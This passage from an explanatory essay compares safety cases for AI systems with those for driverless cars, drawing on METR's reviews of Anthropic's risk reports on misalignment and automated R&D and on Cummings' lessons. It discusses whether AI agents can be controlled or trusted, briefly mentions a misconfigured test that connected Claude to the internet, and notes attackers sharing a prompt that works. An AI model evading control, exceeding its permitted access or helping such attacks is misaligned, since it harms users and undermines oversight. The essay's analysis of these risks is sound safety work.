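METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

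The reason for agreement matters more than the agreement, because an inability argument (that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm) stops holding as models improve. Greater capability usually makes a car safer and strengthens its safety case, but it lets an AI agent do more damage if it misbehaves. The developer then needs evidence that the agent can be controlled or trusted, and METR found that evidence weak.

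In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI dangerously speeding up research was low for the models of mid-July. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When METR reviewed the February version of the section, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

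These reviews are more searching than anything published about a driverless car's safety case, but they have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as "relatively lightweight", based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore cannot check many of the reasons for METR's conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that METR ran at four companies, which reduces the dependence on what one developer chooses to write about itself.

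### Lessons from driving, and where they fail

Missy Cummings, the engineer who questioned Waymo's reliance on remote staff, drew five lessons for AI in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). The first is that automation replaces human operating errors with human coding errors. Examples include Uber's one-second delay before braking and, more broadly, the misconfigured test that connected Claude to the internet. Cummings also argues that AI failures are hard to predict, that statistical guesses differ from judgement under uncertainty, and that AI needs maintenance as much as development.

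Her fifth lesson concerns effects on whole systems. A driverless car that stops when it meets a situation it can't handle may be safe on its own, but many stopping at once can block a city's streets, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Companies that use the same language model could likewise all have the same failure on the same day. A failure rate per message does not show this risk, because the rate is the same whether a thousand failures are spread over a year or happen within an hour.

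One argument against the analogy with autonomous vehicles is that a car has one task and operates among people who mostly want to avoid a crash, whereas a general AI system has no fixed list of tasks and some of its users want it to fail. Ordinary use provides little evidence of how the system would withstand a determined attacker, who needs to find only one prompt that works and can then share it.

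In some ways, though, AI systems are easier to test than cars. Developers can ask a model the same question a million times without endangering anyone, read the exact probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and examine its internal activity. A text conversation in a test can be identical to a real one, so tests can avoid the kind of error that inaccurate models of brakes or lidar introduce into driving simulations. A popular chatbot also handles more messages in a day than Waymo's fleet has driven miles in total, so developers can measure common failures quickly.

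The most important difference between autonomous vehicles and general AI systems is how much harm a single failure can do. Waymo could expand city by city because each mistake endangered only a few people, and the company could restrict its cars or update their software within days or weeks. Developers can also release an AI model gradually, and this works well when the failures are wrong answers or badly written code. It works less well when a single failure could be enough for a catastrophe, such as giving a user instructions for a biological weapon. A company also cannot recall the copies of a model after publishing its weights.
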